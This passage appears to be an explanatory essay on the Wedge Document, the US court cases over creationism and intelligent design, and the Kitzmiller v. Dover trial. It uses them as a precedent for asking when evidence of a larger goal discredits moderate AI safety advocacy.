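# The Wedge Document and the Dover Trial as a Precedent for AI Safety Advocacy: What Happens When a Moderate Public Case Is Shown to Serve a Larger Goal

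## Background: creationism in US schools, intelligent design, and AI safety advocacy

Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause, which its proponents leave unnamed, explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. Its main promoter is the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that has presented it to schools and the public as a scientific theory. In February 1999 one of the institute's internal strategy papers, the Wedge Document, appeared on the web and revealed religious and cultural goals behind the campaign. The document was part of the evidence when a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled in December 2005 that the Dover school board had violated the Constitution by bringing intelligent design into biology classes. Critics now similarly accuse people who campaign for limits on artificial intelligence (AI) of asking in public for modest rules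 while working towards something much larger.

The Dover ruling came late in a long series of lawsuits over creation and evolution in public schools. Each defeat for creationists shaped how their next campaign presented its case.

### How the courts closed one route after another

The lawsuits depend on the Establishment Clause, the opening words of the First Amendment to the US Constitution: "Congress shall make no law respecting an establishment of religion." The clause forbids government bodies to establish or favour a religion. It names only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends it to the states, and so to public school boards. Churches, private schools and parents can still teach any account of creation.

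For the first half of the twentieth century, religious opponents of evolution tried to ban teaching it. Tennessee passed such a law in 1925 and prosecuted a teacher, John Scopes, under it that year. The state's supreme court upheld the law in 1927 but threw out the conviction because the judge rather than the jury had set the $100 fine. Arkansas voters adopted a similar ban in 1928. Tennessee's law had openly protected the biblical story of creation, while Arkansas's left out the Bible and made it a crime to teach "that mankind ascended or descended from a lower order of animals."

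Arkansas seems never to have prosecuted anyone under its law against teaching evolution. In 1965 the Little Rock schools adopted a biology textbook with a chapter on evolution, and Susan Epperson, a tenth-grade teacher, was supposed to teach from it even though she could lose her job under the law for doing so. She sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968). The state had offered no justification apart from the religious views of some of its citizens. The law did not mention the Bible, as Tennessee's had, but the justices had no doubt that the motive was the same. They supposed that publicity around the Scopes trial might have led Arkansas to be less explicit, and they cited a newspaper advertisement from the 1928 campaign for the law, headlined "The Bible or atheism, which?"

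After bans on teaching evolution ended, opponents of evolution tried to get the biblical account taught alongside it. Several states considered or passed laws giving the biblical account equal time, and a federal appeals court struck one down in 1975 because it gave the Bible's version a preferred position. Opponents then kept the content but changed the vocabulary. They promoted "creation science", the claim that scientific data supported a sudden creation, and asked schools to teach it beside evolution as a rival theory.

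By then the Supreme Court had combined its rules on government and religion into the Lemon test, named after the 1971 case *Lemon v. Kurtzman*. Under the test, a government act was unconstitutional if it lacked a secular purpose, if its main effect was to advance or inhibit religion, or if it entangled government excessively with religion.

In 1981, Arkansas passed Act 590, which required schools to give "balanced treatment" to creation science and evolution. Bishops of the Methodist, Episcopal, Roman Catholic and African Methodist Episcopal churches were among those who sued. Much of Judge William Overton's opinion concerns where the law came from. Paul Ellwanger, a respiratory therapist in South Carolina, had drafted it as a model for any state to adopt. The Arkansas Senate passed it after a few minutes' discussion, and a House committee considered it for fifteen minutes without hearing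 from any scientists.

The plaintiffs obtained Ellwanger's letters by subpoena. In one, he called the fight a battle "between God and anti-God forces" and advised Louisiana state senator Bill Keith to choose grassroots leaders who were not ministers, since ministers could work behind the scenes. He told a Florida senator that supporters who wanted to testify to their faith should do so in a separate attached note, in case the letter reached someone they were trying to convince. He had also changed "creationism" to "creation science" in the model bill because he thought people found "creationism" too religious. Overton (1982), in *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed*, read the correspondence as showing awareness of "a religious crusade, coupled with a desire to conceal this fact."

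The letters were only part of the evidence behind Overton's decision. He wrote that the religious aims of the drafter and the local lobbyists might not be very persuasive by themselves. He considered them together with the sponsor's public statements, the lack of any legislative inquiry and the state's long history of opposing evolution, and concluded that the legislature had acted to advance religion.

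Overton then asked whether creation science was science, because a law with real educational value might have had a main effect that was not religious. The Act's definition of creation science included creation from nothing, a worldwide flood and a relatively young earth. Drawing on expert witnesses, Overton described science as guided by natural law, explanatory by reference to natural law, testable, tentative and falsifiable. Creation from nothing by a supernatural power met none of the conditions he applied to it. Since creation science was not science, he reasoned, the Act's only real effect was to advance religion.

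Overton's ruling was binding only in his Arkansas district. But the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, notes in *McLean v. Arkansas* that the Supreme Court considered the ruling five years later. The new case was about a Louisiana law sponsored by Senator Keith, whom Ellwanger had advised. The law didn't require schools to teach evolution or creation science, but a school that taught one had to teach the other. The law's stated purpose was academic freedom.

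In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's creation science law by seven votes to two. The majority wrote that judges normally accept a legislature's account of its own purpose, but that the account must be "sincere and not a sham." Louisiana's stated purpose, protecting academic freedom, did not fit the law. Teachers could already present any scientific theory, so the law gave them no new freedom. It required curriculum guides for creation science but not for evolution, and it protected only teachers of creation science from discrimination. Keith had told a hearing that he would prefer schools to teach neither. He said he objected to evolution because it supported religious views opposed to his own. The justices also quoted Ellwanger's line about God and anti-God forces.

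*Edwards* made the prohibition national, but the Court said schools might validly teach "a variety of scientific theories about the origins of humankind" if the clear intent was to improve science teaching. Anyone who still wanted biology classes to teach an alternative to evolution now needed one that qualified as science, and a nonreligious reason for teaching it.

### Why purpose decided these cases

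A person's motive for making a claim usually has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A chemist who badly wants a prize can still be right about a molecule. Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim by its origin or its holder's motive instead of by the evidence.

Under the Establishment Clause, the same government act can be lawful or unlawful depending on why officials do it. A state may choose its own curriculum, but it may not remove a scientific theory because the theory conflicts with one group's reading of Genesis. Similarly, employment law lets an employer dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not for her race. A judge can therefore find that a legislature had a religious purpose without ruling on the scientific evidence, and that finding does not show that the legislature's favoured theory is false. Overton kept motive and truth separate when he wrote that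 he would never discredit testimony because of a witness's religious beliefs.

Some justices doubted that courts could identify the motives behind a law. In *Epperson*, Hugo Black agreed to strike down the Arkansas law only because it was vague. He wrote that motives are too hard to determine, and that the voters of 1928 might merely have wanted to keep a controversial subject out of the schools. Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Edwards*, called the search for a legislator's true motive "almost always an impossible task." A senator might vote for a bill to bring jobs to his district, repay a favour or please a donor. Scalia also questioned how many members of the majority must have the forbidden motive for a court to strike down a law. He thought one sincere secular purpose should save a law even if its supporters also had religious reasons, and pointed out that religious activism had helped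 to abolish slavery.

The endorsement test got around part of this difficulty. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed it in 1984, and a majority of the Supreme Court first used it in 1989. Under this test, a judge asks whether a reasonable, objective observer would see a government act as approval of religion. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), the Dover case, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania explained that this imaginary observer knows the policy's wording and origins, the history of the community and the wider social setting. The judge has to establish what message the act conveyed to someone with that knowledge, but not what any official privately wanted. The test therefore allowed a good deal of evidence about the history of a movement, including papers that local officials had never seen.

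The Supreme Court no longer uses either test. In 2022 it sided with a football coach who prayed on the field after games, said it had "long ago abandoned" the Lemon test and its endorsement variant, and told courts to look to history and original meaning instead. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022) that the justices had not overruled the older decisions that struck down government acts for their religious purpose or effect, which left the standing of those decisions unclear. The change has affected classrooms. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected a requirement to post the Ten Commandments in schools, but a federal appeals court has now ruled that Texas may enforce a 2025 law requiring schools to display donated posters of them, Edison reported in *Texas can require Ten Commandments in classrooms, court says* (2026). Civil rights advocates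 have asked the Supreme Court to review the Texas law, ABC News reported in *Supreme Court asked to review law requiring the Ten Commandments in public schools* (2026). If parents brought a suit like the Dover one today, it would have to rest at least partly on other grounds.

### Intelligent design and the Discovery Institute

Intelligent design took its current form after *Edwards*. Its definition does not mention Genesis, a flood or the age of the earth. Its proponents argue from the "purposeful arrangement of parts". They say that people infer a designer when the parts of a thing work together towards an end, and that some biological systems appear to have parts arranged this way. Two scientists who testified for the Dover school board, Michael Behe and Scott Minnich, accepted that this was the argument William Paley, an English clergyman, had made early in the nineteenth century. Paley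 concluded that the designer was God. Intelligent design does not officially draw that conclusion, although both witnesses said they personally believed the designer was God.

That silence about the designer may be scientific modesty, since a cell could conceivably show signs of design without showing who designed it. *Of Pandas and People*, the textbook to which the Dover board referred its students, took this line and left the designer's identity to religion and philosophy. The silence may instead be a way around the *Edwards* ruling. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania took this second view and called the designer "tactically unnamed." The definition alone cannot show which reading is right, which is why the movement's internal papers became so important.

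Most of those papers came from the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank founded by Bruce Chapman. In 1995 it held a conference called "The Death of Materialism and the Renewal of Culture," materialism being the view that matter and physical laws account for everything. The Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture grew out of that conference, opened in 1996, and led the campaign for intelligent design. It became the Center for Science and Culture in 2002. Stephen Meyer founded the center within the institute, and the center's best-known adviser was Phillip Johnson, who wrote *Darwin on Trial* (1991).

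### AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocates seek rules, research or restraint that would prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The mildest proposals are transparency rules that would require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Other advocates want outside audits, government testing before release, or legal liability for damage. Some go further and campaign for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People who agree on a reporting rule may disagree sharply about a halt. Many advocates take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the money for AI safety work has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning.

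Some advocates who fear extinction lead with other concerns, such as fraud, cyberattacks or harm to children. This is moderate framing, in which advocates present a cause through its more acceptable claims while holding stronger beliefs or aims. One reason to do this is that a legislator who would dismiss extinction as science fiction may still act on a harm that constituents have already suffered. Another is that a small rule can attract allies who do not share the larger fear. Other advocates lead with the milder concerns because those worry them most, and they have no larger goal to hide. Some cases are harder to classify. An advocate who has written openly about extinction for years but leaves it out when addressing a committee may have kept something from that committee, even though the belief is public.

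Ellwanger's letters counted against the Arkansas law because the Constitution made the law's purpose a legal issue. A rule requiring AI companies to report accidents faces no such test, and its merits do not depend on what its sponsors fear. But legislators and voters may want to know where a first step is meant to lead, and whether the people asking for it have been honest with them. This leaves the question of when proof of a larger goal discredits a moderate case.

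## What the Wedge Document said and how it became public, 1991 to 2004

Phillip Johnson pursued the main idea of the Wedge Document for years before anyone wrote it down as a plan. He taught criminal law at the University of California, Berkeley, and had become a Christian in his late thirties, when his first marriage broke up. On sabbatical in London in 1987, he bought *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins's defence of natural selection, and thought he recognised the methods of a clever lawyer with a weak case. In *The Making of a Revolution*, a December 1997 profile in Christianity Today, Johnson said that Dawkins defined science as the search for material causes. He argued that once a definition has ruled out a creator, something like Darwinism has to be true and nobody needs evidence for it.

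Johnson's first book on the subject was *Darwin on Trial* (1991). Christianity Today's *A Response* (1991) said it was useful that the author came from Berkeley, because critics could not caricature him as a fundamentalist. It said his being a law professor also helped, since outsiders can sometimes see what is wrong with a field's ruling ideas. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called the book "full of errors, badly argued" in *Scientific American* in 1992. Thirty-nine academics then signed a letter defending Johnson, which went to thousands of professors. The Louisiana philosopher Barbara Forrest found in *How Intelligent Design Creationism Is Wedging Its Way* (2001) that nine of the signers later became fellows of the Discovery Institute's center.

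Johnson's potential allies disagreed about how and when God had created the world. Young-earth creationists, gathered around the Institute for Creation Research, believed that God had made it a few thousand years ago. Other Christians in science accepted an ancient earth but saw signs of design in nature, and still others accepted evolution as God's way of creating. Johnson kept a truce with the young-earth group and refused every invitation to denounce it. He told Christianity Today, "Let's unite around the Creator," and proposed leaving the age of the earth for later. But he told Christians who accepted evolution that their position was incoherent.

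Genesis divided these groups, so Johnson left it out. "Get the Bible and the Book of Genesis out of the debate," he advised in an interview with Touchstone (2002), a Christian magazine. He wanted to press the question of whether nature could do the creating on its own or needed a Creator. In 1996 he had also argued that any mention of the Bible reminded people of *Inherit the Wind*, the play and film based on the Scopes trial, and that this "closes minds instead of opening them." He also declined to say how he thought life had arisen. When scientists asked, he answered that the public could reject their account without supplying another.

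The approach also had a legal advantage, because after *Edwards* an argument that left out Genesis was more likely to pass as science in a public school. Johnson, who had clerked for Chief Justice Earl Warren, surely knew this, but he justified the approach as a way to get a hearing and keep allies together.

Johnson told Christian audiences where the single question led. On 13 May 2001 he told an evangelical congregation in Hershey, Pennsylvania, that he always preached on creation from the Gospel of John, because Genesis drew people into hard questions about days and rocks. In the text of that address, *Evolution And Christian Faith*, he said the debate "is about whether God is real or imaginary." He finished with Jesus's question to his disciples, "Who do you say I am?" At a conference called "Reclaiming America for Christ" in February 1999, he had laid out the same route in stages. The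 first was to convince people that Darwinism is inherently atheistic, so that the argument became one about God's existence. People could then learn the truth of the Bible, face "the question of sin," and finally meet Jesus. In his 1997 book *Defeating Darwinism by Opening Minds*, he told readers that they "should affirm the reality of God by challenging the domination of materialism."

Schools and the general press heard mostly about evidence. In March 1998 Stephen Meyer, the center's director, published a Spokane newspaper column headlined "Let Schools Provide Fuller Disclosure." He wrote that intelligent design was "an inference from biological data, not a deduction from religious authority." The Discovery Institute quoted the line years later in *The “Wedge Document”*, its defence of the strategy. In May 2000 the institute brought speakers to Washington to brief members of Congress and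 their staff on what it called the scientific evidence of intelligent design. After the Dover trial, Johnson presented intelligent design as a testable science in an interview for PBS's *In Defense of Intelligent Design*.

An early school dispute shows how the institute argued in public. For nearly ten years, Roger DeHart, a high-school science teacher north of Seattle, had replaced part of the approved biology textbook with readings that included *Of Pandas and People*. When parents and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected in 1999, the institute presented the case as an attack on a teacher's academic freedom, as Roger Downey reported in Seattle Weekly's *Discovery’s Creation*. As more school boards took an interest, the institute stopped asking them to teach intelligent design and asked only that students hear about a scientific dispute over evolution, under the slogan "teach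 the controversy."

A person can sincerely believe that cells show evidence of design and also hope that the evidence will bring people to God. Johnson complicated that defence when he told *World*, a Christian magazine, in 1996 that this "isn't really, and never has been, a debate about science" but one about religion and philosophy. Forrest took the remark as an admission that the movement had nothing to do with science. It can also be read more mildly, since Johnson thought biologists believed in evolution because of how they defined science, which made the dispute philosophical on both sides. Either way, a school board that heard only about biological data had not heard what Johnson considered the main point.

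### The plan on paper

Staff at the center drafted the Wedge Document in 1998. It ran to about ten pages and named no author. The drafters began by crediting the belief that God created human beings in his image with most of the West's achievements, including democracy, human rights and free enterprise. Darwin, Marx and Freud, they wrote, had replaced this belief with a picture of people as animals or machines. They called this picture materialism and blamed it for moral relativism, for a loss of personal responsibility in criminal justice and welfare, and for coercive government programs that promised heaven on earth. They wrote that the center "seeks nothing less than the overthrow of materialism and its cultural legacies."

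Most of these complaints are about law, morals and politics, but the plan started with biology because the Wedge Document treated the social consequences as symptoms and scientific materialism as their source. It compared materialist science to a giant tree, which a small wedge can split "when applied at its weakest points." Johnson's criticism of Darwinism was the thin edge of the wedge. Next came *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), in which the biochemist Michael Behe argued that some of the cell's molecular machinery was too complex for natural selection to have built. Intelligent design would broaden the wedge by adding a positive theory to the criticism. The document promised that this theory would replace the dominance of materialism with "a science consonant with Christian and theistic convictions."

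The drafters divided the work into three phases, which they expected to overlap. They planned to achieve many of the aims of the first two and begin the third between 1999 and 2003.

Phase I was research, writing and publication. The center would pay for fellowships, the biologist Paul Chien's work on Chinese fossils, and a molecular biology program under Douglas Axe. The drafters called this phase essential to everything after it. Without solid scholarship, they wrote, the project would be "just another attempt to indoctrinate instead of persuade."

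Phase II was publicity. The center would cultivate journalists, talk-show hosts, congressional staff, college presidents and other influential people, and try to get a documentary onto public television. It would also build popular support among "our natural constituency, namely, Christians," mainly through seminars in apologetics, the reasoned defence of religious faith. The seminars were meant to equip believers with "new scientific evidences that support the faith" and to spread the ideas more widely.

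Phase III was "cultural confrontation and renewal." Once the research had matured and the public was ready, the center would challenge materialist scientists at university conferences. It would look into legal help if anyone resisted "the integration of design theory into public school science curricula." It would also turn to the social sciences and humanities to address the social consequences of materialism.

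The Wedge Document placed two "governing goals" above its phases. The first was the defeat of scientific materialism, along with the harm that the drafters thought it had done to morals, culture and politics. The second was to replace materialism with a "theistic understanding that nature and human beings are created by God." Its twenty-year goals were for intelligent design to become the dominant perspective in science and to "permeate our religious, cultural, moral and political life." Its five-year objectives combined numerical targets for books, articles and states with cultural changes, such as a major Christian denomination repudiating Darwinism and opinion polls shifting on sexuality, abortion and belief in God.

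The second governing goal is the most damaging sentence in the paper because it identifies the designer as God, while proponents left the designer unnamed in public. The institute's defenders can fairly answer that a theory's sponsors may hope for more than the theory itself establishes. But that distinction depends on there being a theory with evidence of its own, which Phase I was meant to produce.

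Phase I was also the weakest part of the program. Johnson had conceded in 1996 that the movement did not yet have a new theory of origins and needed people who could get thinking moving in the right direction. When Forrest searched the scientific databases in 2000, she found no published research that supported intelligent design as a biological theory. Chien, who was trained in chemistry and biology and studied how shore animals cope with metals, had published nothing on the Chinese fossils. He told an interviewer that he was more interested in "working on the popular level." Meanwhile, Forrest counted five major conferences between 1992 and mid-2000, with a sixth planned for that November at Yale. Early in 2000 the center also put a lesson plan for schools on its website, then soon put it behind a password. The Wedge Document described its phases as only roughly chronological, so this order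 of work did not break the plan. But the center went ahead with publicity and school materials without the scholarship that, by the document's own account, separated persuasion from indoctrination.

### The leak

In late January 1999 Matt Duss, who worked part-time in the mail room of a human-resources firm in downtown Seattle, received a document to copy. As Seattle Weekly told the story seven years later, someone had stamped it "TOP SECRET" and "NOT FOR DISTRIBUTION." The cover had the title *The Wedge* above a pyramid-shaped diagram, which was printed over a blurred reproduction of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. Duss leafed through the document, did the job and kept a copy. Within a week he had shown it to a friend, Tim Rhodes, who was also interested in disputes about evolution. Rhodes scanned it and posted it on the web on 5 February.

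Almost nothing happened. Few people outside Seattle had heard of the Discovery Institute, and news still travelled slowly online. When Forrest wrote about the document a year later, she knew only that it had surfaced anonymously, and she dated its appearance to March. The public learned the two men's names in February 2006, when Seattle Weekly published its account along with scans of the original. The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolution, then combined the scans into a single downloadable file in *The True History of the Wedge* (2006).

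An anonymous text on the web could have been a hoax, and for some time the center neither confirmed nor denied that it was genuine. Forrest found the best evidence on the institute's own website, where on 18 March 2000 she read pages, apparently from the center's earliest days, with the same wording as the document's introduction. A month later the site refused her access to that directory, and by mid-May the pages were gone. She argued that the center's activities would reveal the strategy even if the document were a forgery, and she matched at least one activity to nearly every major goal in the plan except research. Meyer later acknowledged that the document was real.

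The institute has disputed the suggestion that it was evasive. Its staff wrote that Forrest could simply have asked them whether the document was genuine. In a 2006 letter to Seattle Weekly, Robert Crowther, the center's spokesman, wrote that the institute had never professed ignorance of the document, which had been on its website with a rebuttal "for years." Downey replied that he had accused the institute of professing ignorance of the document's origins and authorship, and that it was still doing so.

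Forrest and the biologist Paul Gross expanded her essay into a book, *Creationism's Trojan Horse* (Oxford University Press, 2004). It traced the movement's religious origins and funding, and brought the Wedge Document to readers who had never seen the websites where critics discussed it. Jonathan Witt of the Discovery Institute complained of "a tone of paranoia" on every page. Allan Harvey, who reviewed the book for a journal of Christians in science, faulted Forrest and Gross's grasp of theology but thought their thoroughness made the book worth reading.

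### "So What?"

The book helped prompt the Discovery Institute to publish a full reply early in 2004, nearly five years after the leak by the institute's own count. The reply was subtitled "So What?" and included the whole Wedge Document at the end. The institute's staff wrote that they had long ignored the critics and enjoyed the notoriety, but that the claims had begun to spread to the mainstream media.

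In its reply, the institute called the paper "an early fundraising proposal" that had become an urban legend, and it was still using that description in November 2005, according to Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's 'Wedge' Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005). The fundraising description is plausible, because the drafters wrote of what they could achieve "with adequate support" and ended with a progress summary that listed books, broadcasts and articles, as charities do for donors. The timing also fits. In the fall of 1998 Fieldstead & Company, the conservative Christian philanthropist Howard Ahmanson's organization, raised its grant to $300,000 a year for five years. Two other foundations with Christian roots also increased their support, and the center expected a budget of more than $1 million for 1999. This evidence does not prove that those donors read the paper.

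The document's fundraising purpose does not make it less reliable as evidence of what the center wanted. Applicants may exaggerate to please a donor, but they are also telling the donor what they will do with the money. The institute did not claim to have exaggerated. It went through passages that critics had found offensive and wrote that it still affirmed all of them. "We admit it," it wrote of the overthrow of materialism. It wrote "So what?" about the fact that many of the fellows, though not all, believed in God, and that most of them thought that belief had been good for Western culture.

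The Discovery Institute had specific evidence against the charge of secrecy. Much of the text had already appeared on its website and in the center's brochure, its fellows had discussed the strategy at conferences, and Johnson had published a book about it in 2000. The institute denied wanting theocracy and pointed out that its board had a Jewish chairman when critics first raised that fear. It said "consonant with" theism meant only compatible with it, and that design arguments had scientific premises even if they had religious implications. It added that motives were irrelevant to whether those arguments were sound.

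The reply defended the opening lines about the image of God, the overthrow of materialism, the warning about indoctrination and the phrase about Christian convictions. However, it did not discuss the second governing goal, the "natural constituency," the apologetics seminars or the possible legal action over school curricula. Those passages were in the full text at the end of the reply, but the reply did not explain how they fitted a campaign that rested on biological data.

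The institute had a good case against its wilder critics. One group had called the document a plan "to have religion control" science, everyday life, laws and education. The Wedge Document proposed books, conferences, seminars and broadcasts, and did not call for an established church or laws requiring belief. It relied on persuasion except in public schools, where students can't avoid a biology lesson the way an adult can ignore a book or leave a seminar.

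### Who knew, and what the leak added

Johnson's 2000 book, *The Wedge of Truth*, is weak evidence that the strategy had never been secret, because it came out a year after the leak. His article "The Wedge" is also weak evidence, because Touchstone (1999) printed it in the summer after the leak. The institute could have cited better evidence. Johnson's 1997 book had a chapter on the wedge, subtitled "A Strategy for Truth." The Christianity Today profile from the same year described the strategy by name and reported that keeping the Bible out of the discussion was part of it. In January 1996, the magazine's review of an earlier Johnson book quoted him as saying that evolution mattered mainly as "a culturally dominant creation story." The center's mission page, which called for overthrowing materialism, was also publicly available online until the spring of 2000.

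Some of this reached secular readers too. The Washington Examiner's *REASON'S CHAMPION*, a sympathetic article on Johnson, described his wish to bring religious language back into public life. In 1999 the philosopher Robert Pennock, a critic, described the wedge strategy from Johnson's own writings. In an essay on Christianity Today's website, Pennock found it hard to reconcile Johnson's determination to keep the Bible out of the debate with his habit of citing scripture. A diligent reporter could have discovered without the leak that the movement's leading figure had religious aims.

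Although the goal was public, it was largely hidden from the people it concerned. The center's donors, church audiences and readers of Christian magazines knew about it. The people whom the movement was asking to change a curriculum, including school boards, teachers and parents, mostly heard about gaps in the evidence for evolution and fairness to students. Johnson kept the Bible out of the discussion partly to calm fears that he was secretly promoting fundamentalism. He may have believed those fears were unfair, but avoiding the subject also kept listeners from judging that for themselves. In this limited sense the movement concealed its goal selectively, which was closer to a politician giving different speeches to different crowds than to a conspiracy.

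The stamps on the cover suggest something stronger, but they show only that someone wanted to limit the paper's circulation, not that every idea in it was secret. The introduction plainly was not. The center's later changes of image are similarly suggestive. It dropped "renewal" from its name, which the National Center for Science Education's *A Crystal Anniversary for the Wedge Document* attributes to a wish to escape the religious reference. Its logo went from Michelangelo's Adam to a picture of God creating DNA, and then to a galactic nebula. An organization proud of its religious aims had less reason to make those changes, but the center also put the Wedge Document on its own website, which it would hardly have done if it were determined to hide those aims.

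The leaked document showed that the institute itself was committed to the strategy, which Johnson's books had not. Until then its staff could treat Johnson's sermons as one man's faith, but this plan was in the center's name, and one of its governing goals was to promote the belief that God created human beings. Forrest pointed out that Johnson had talked openly about the strategy without setting out its logistics, whereas the document put laboratory research, apologetics seminars and possible lawsuits over school curricula into one program and set their order. It also connected the biology to abortion and sexuality, subjects that the case for "teaching the controversy" never needed to mention.

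The Wedge Document also mattered because it put all this in one place. Forrest had to assemble Johnson's views from interviews, conference reports and religious magazines, and a defender could question the context of each quotation. Anyone could read the Wedge Document in half an hour. By 2004, a school board member could find out what intelligent design was meant to lead to on the Discovery Institute's own website.

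## How the Dover trial proved a religious purpose, 2004 to 2005

On 18 October 2004, the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted six to three to change its ninth-grade biology course. Under the new policy, students would "be made aware of gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of other theories, including intelligent design. Before the vote no board member explained what intelligent design was or how it would improve science teaching. Casey and Jeff Brown, two of the three who voted no, resigned that night.

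A month later the district announced a four-paragraph statement for teachers to read aloud. Students would hear that Darwin's theory was not a fact, that intelligent design offered a different explanation of life's origin, and that they could consult *Of Pandas and People* to learn more. The biology teachers refused to read it because they thought it passed off intelligent design as science. In January 2005 administrators read it to the students themselves and added that the teachers would not answer questions about it.

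By then eleven parents had sued. Tammy Kitzmiller, who had a child in the ninth grade, gave the case its name. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, Americans United for Separation of Church and State and a private law firm represented the parents. The Thomas More Law Center, a conservative Christian law firm, defended the board. Judge John E. Jones III heard the case without a jury from 26 September to 4 November 2005. Dover's voters had replaced most of the board by the time he ruled on 20 December. His 139-page *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, 2005) held that the policy failed both the endorsement test and the Lemon test, and barred the district from keeping it.

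The Discovery Institute had not wanted this case. One of its lawyers, Seth Cooper, contacted board member William Buckingham before June 2004, and they discussed whether schools could legally teach intelligent design. The institute sent Buckingham a book and videos, and two of its lawyers later briefed the board in private. The defendants claimed attorney-client privilege over the calls with Buckingham, so little of that advice came out at trial. After the policy passed, the institute opposed it openly, calling it misguided in December 2004 and asking the board to withdraw it. The following March, Stephen Meyer told the *Seattle Times* that the board "got it wrong" because intelligent design wasn't established enough yet for schools to require it.

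Meyer had been due to testify for the board, along with William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher at the institute's center, and John Angus Campbell, a scholar of rhetoric. All three withdrew before the trial after a dispute with the law center over having their own lawyers at depositions, which are sworn pretrial interviews. Michael Behe and Scott Minnich, both fellows of the institute's center, did testify. The institute also submitted its own brief, which Jones considered.

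The board was therefore not simply carrying out the institute's plan. The parents' lawyers had to examine a national movement to establish what intelligent design was, and they also had to establish why six board members in Dover had voted for it. Their main evidence was the Wedge Document, the early drafts of *Of Pandas and People*, and the board members' own words and conduct.

### The Wedge Document in court

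Barbara Forrest, whose book had traced the movement's origins, testified on 5 October. The defence tried to exclude her, arguing that she was a philosopher with no scientific training. She agreed that she could not judge Behe's claims about the cell. Jones admitted her anyway because of her research on the movement, according to Christian Today's *US Intelligent Design Court Battle Continues with Disputed 'Expert Witness' Testimony*. She told the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania that she had never interviewed the movement's leaders because she wanted to see how they explained themselves to their intended audiences. This was a sensible way to compare what different audiences heard, but she had not asked the leaders to respond to her conclusions.

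The *Transcript of Proceedings* (US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, 2005) shows Forrest going through the Wedge Document passage by passage that afternoon. She said that the institute had acknowledged the document as its own in 2002 and that it was the most concise statement of what the movement was about. One of its five-year objectives was for ten states to start including design theory in their science curricula, and Forrest called Dover a local example of this. The comparison was loose, because the institute had asked Dover to drop its policy and she offered no evidence that the plan had led to the vote.

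Forrest had better evidence than her database searches that the research was missing, because the movement's own leaders had admitted it. Dembski told a conference in 2002 that the research was "lagging behind" the movement's success at getting a cultural hearing. Paul Nelson, another fellow of the center, said in 2004 that the movement still lacked a full theory of how design worked in biology, which he called "a real problem." In February 2005 the Dover board mailed every household a newsletter that called intelligent design a scientific theory. Forrest saw no way to reconcile that claim with Nelson's statement.

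Some of the leaders' writings connected intelligent design itself to religion, as well as their hopes for it. Dembski wrote in 1999 that intelligent design was "the Logos theology of John's Gospel" put into the language of information theory. He was describing the content of intelligent design, whereas a believer can study cells for religious reasons and still produce ordinary science. Jones also cited an article in which Behe argued that the plausibility of intelligent design depended on how far a person believed in God. Behe testified that, for him, intelligent design was a purely scientific project.

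Richard Thompson, who ran the Thomas More Law Center, cross-examined Forrest and had her read out the principles of a secular humanist group she belonged to. She agreed that she did not believe in the supernatural. He then quoted the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Steven Weinberg, who had said that science teaching was "corrosive of religious belief" and that he was glad of it. Thompson asked why the religious hopes of Dembski and Meyer should keep intelligent design out of public schools if the same reasoning did not keep out evolution.

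Forrest answered that Weinberg's personal remarks had little to do with the status of evolutionary theory, whereas intelligent design "is, in essence, a religious belief." Her answer works only if religion was part of the theory itself and not just the faith of its supporters. The Wedge Document could not settle that, because most of it described what the center hoped to achieve. Thompson also pressed Forrest on her book's statement that the movement's ultimate goal was "to create a theocratic state." She stood by it and cited the Wedge Document, but conceded that "simple attempts to persuade are not a problem." Thompson had the stronger argument on this point, since the document proposed persuasion almost everywhere except in public schools. Jones left the theocracy claim out of his discussion of the document.

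Jones found in the Wedge Document "dramatic evidence of ID's religious nature and aspirations." He quoted both of its governing goals, noted its program of apologetics, and compared it to the Institute for Creation Research writings that Overton had considered in Arkansas. He concluded that its goals were cultural and religious "as opposed to scientific." This conclusion was too sweeping, because the plan's first phase was research, although by 2005 the movement had little research to show.

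### A misquotation

Jones also misquoted an important phrase. He wrote twice that the document's goal was to replace science as currently practised with "theistic and Christian science," citing page 6 of exhibit P-140, a copy of the document in the trial record. That phrase does not appear in the text the Discovery Institute published, which reads "a science consonant with Christian and theistic convictions." Forrest had read the correct words aloud in court while the screen showed a copy with a different exhibit number. Jones quoted them correctly in footnote 14, directly below the second misquotation, and cited the same page of P-140.

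The mistake probably began with the parents' lawyers. After a trial without a jury, each side usually gives the judge a draft of the findings it wants. The lawyers' draft, which the TalkOrigins Archive has online as *Plaintiffs' Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, contains nearly the same sentence as the opinion, with the same wrong phrase and page number. The lawyers had also placed the governing goals on page 6, but Jones cited page 4, so he or a clerk seems to have checked that passage against the exhibit but not the one with the wrong phrase.

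The wording matters because the institute maintained that "consonant with" meant only compatible with. A theory can be compatible with Christianity without being based on it, as many Christians believe is true of evolution. "Christian science" suggests that Christian doctrine would supply part of the content. Jones thus replaced a phrase the institute could defend with one it could not. But his conclusion about the document did not depend on the phrase, because the second governing goal, which he quoted accurately, named God as the creator.

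### Footnote 5

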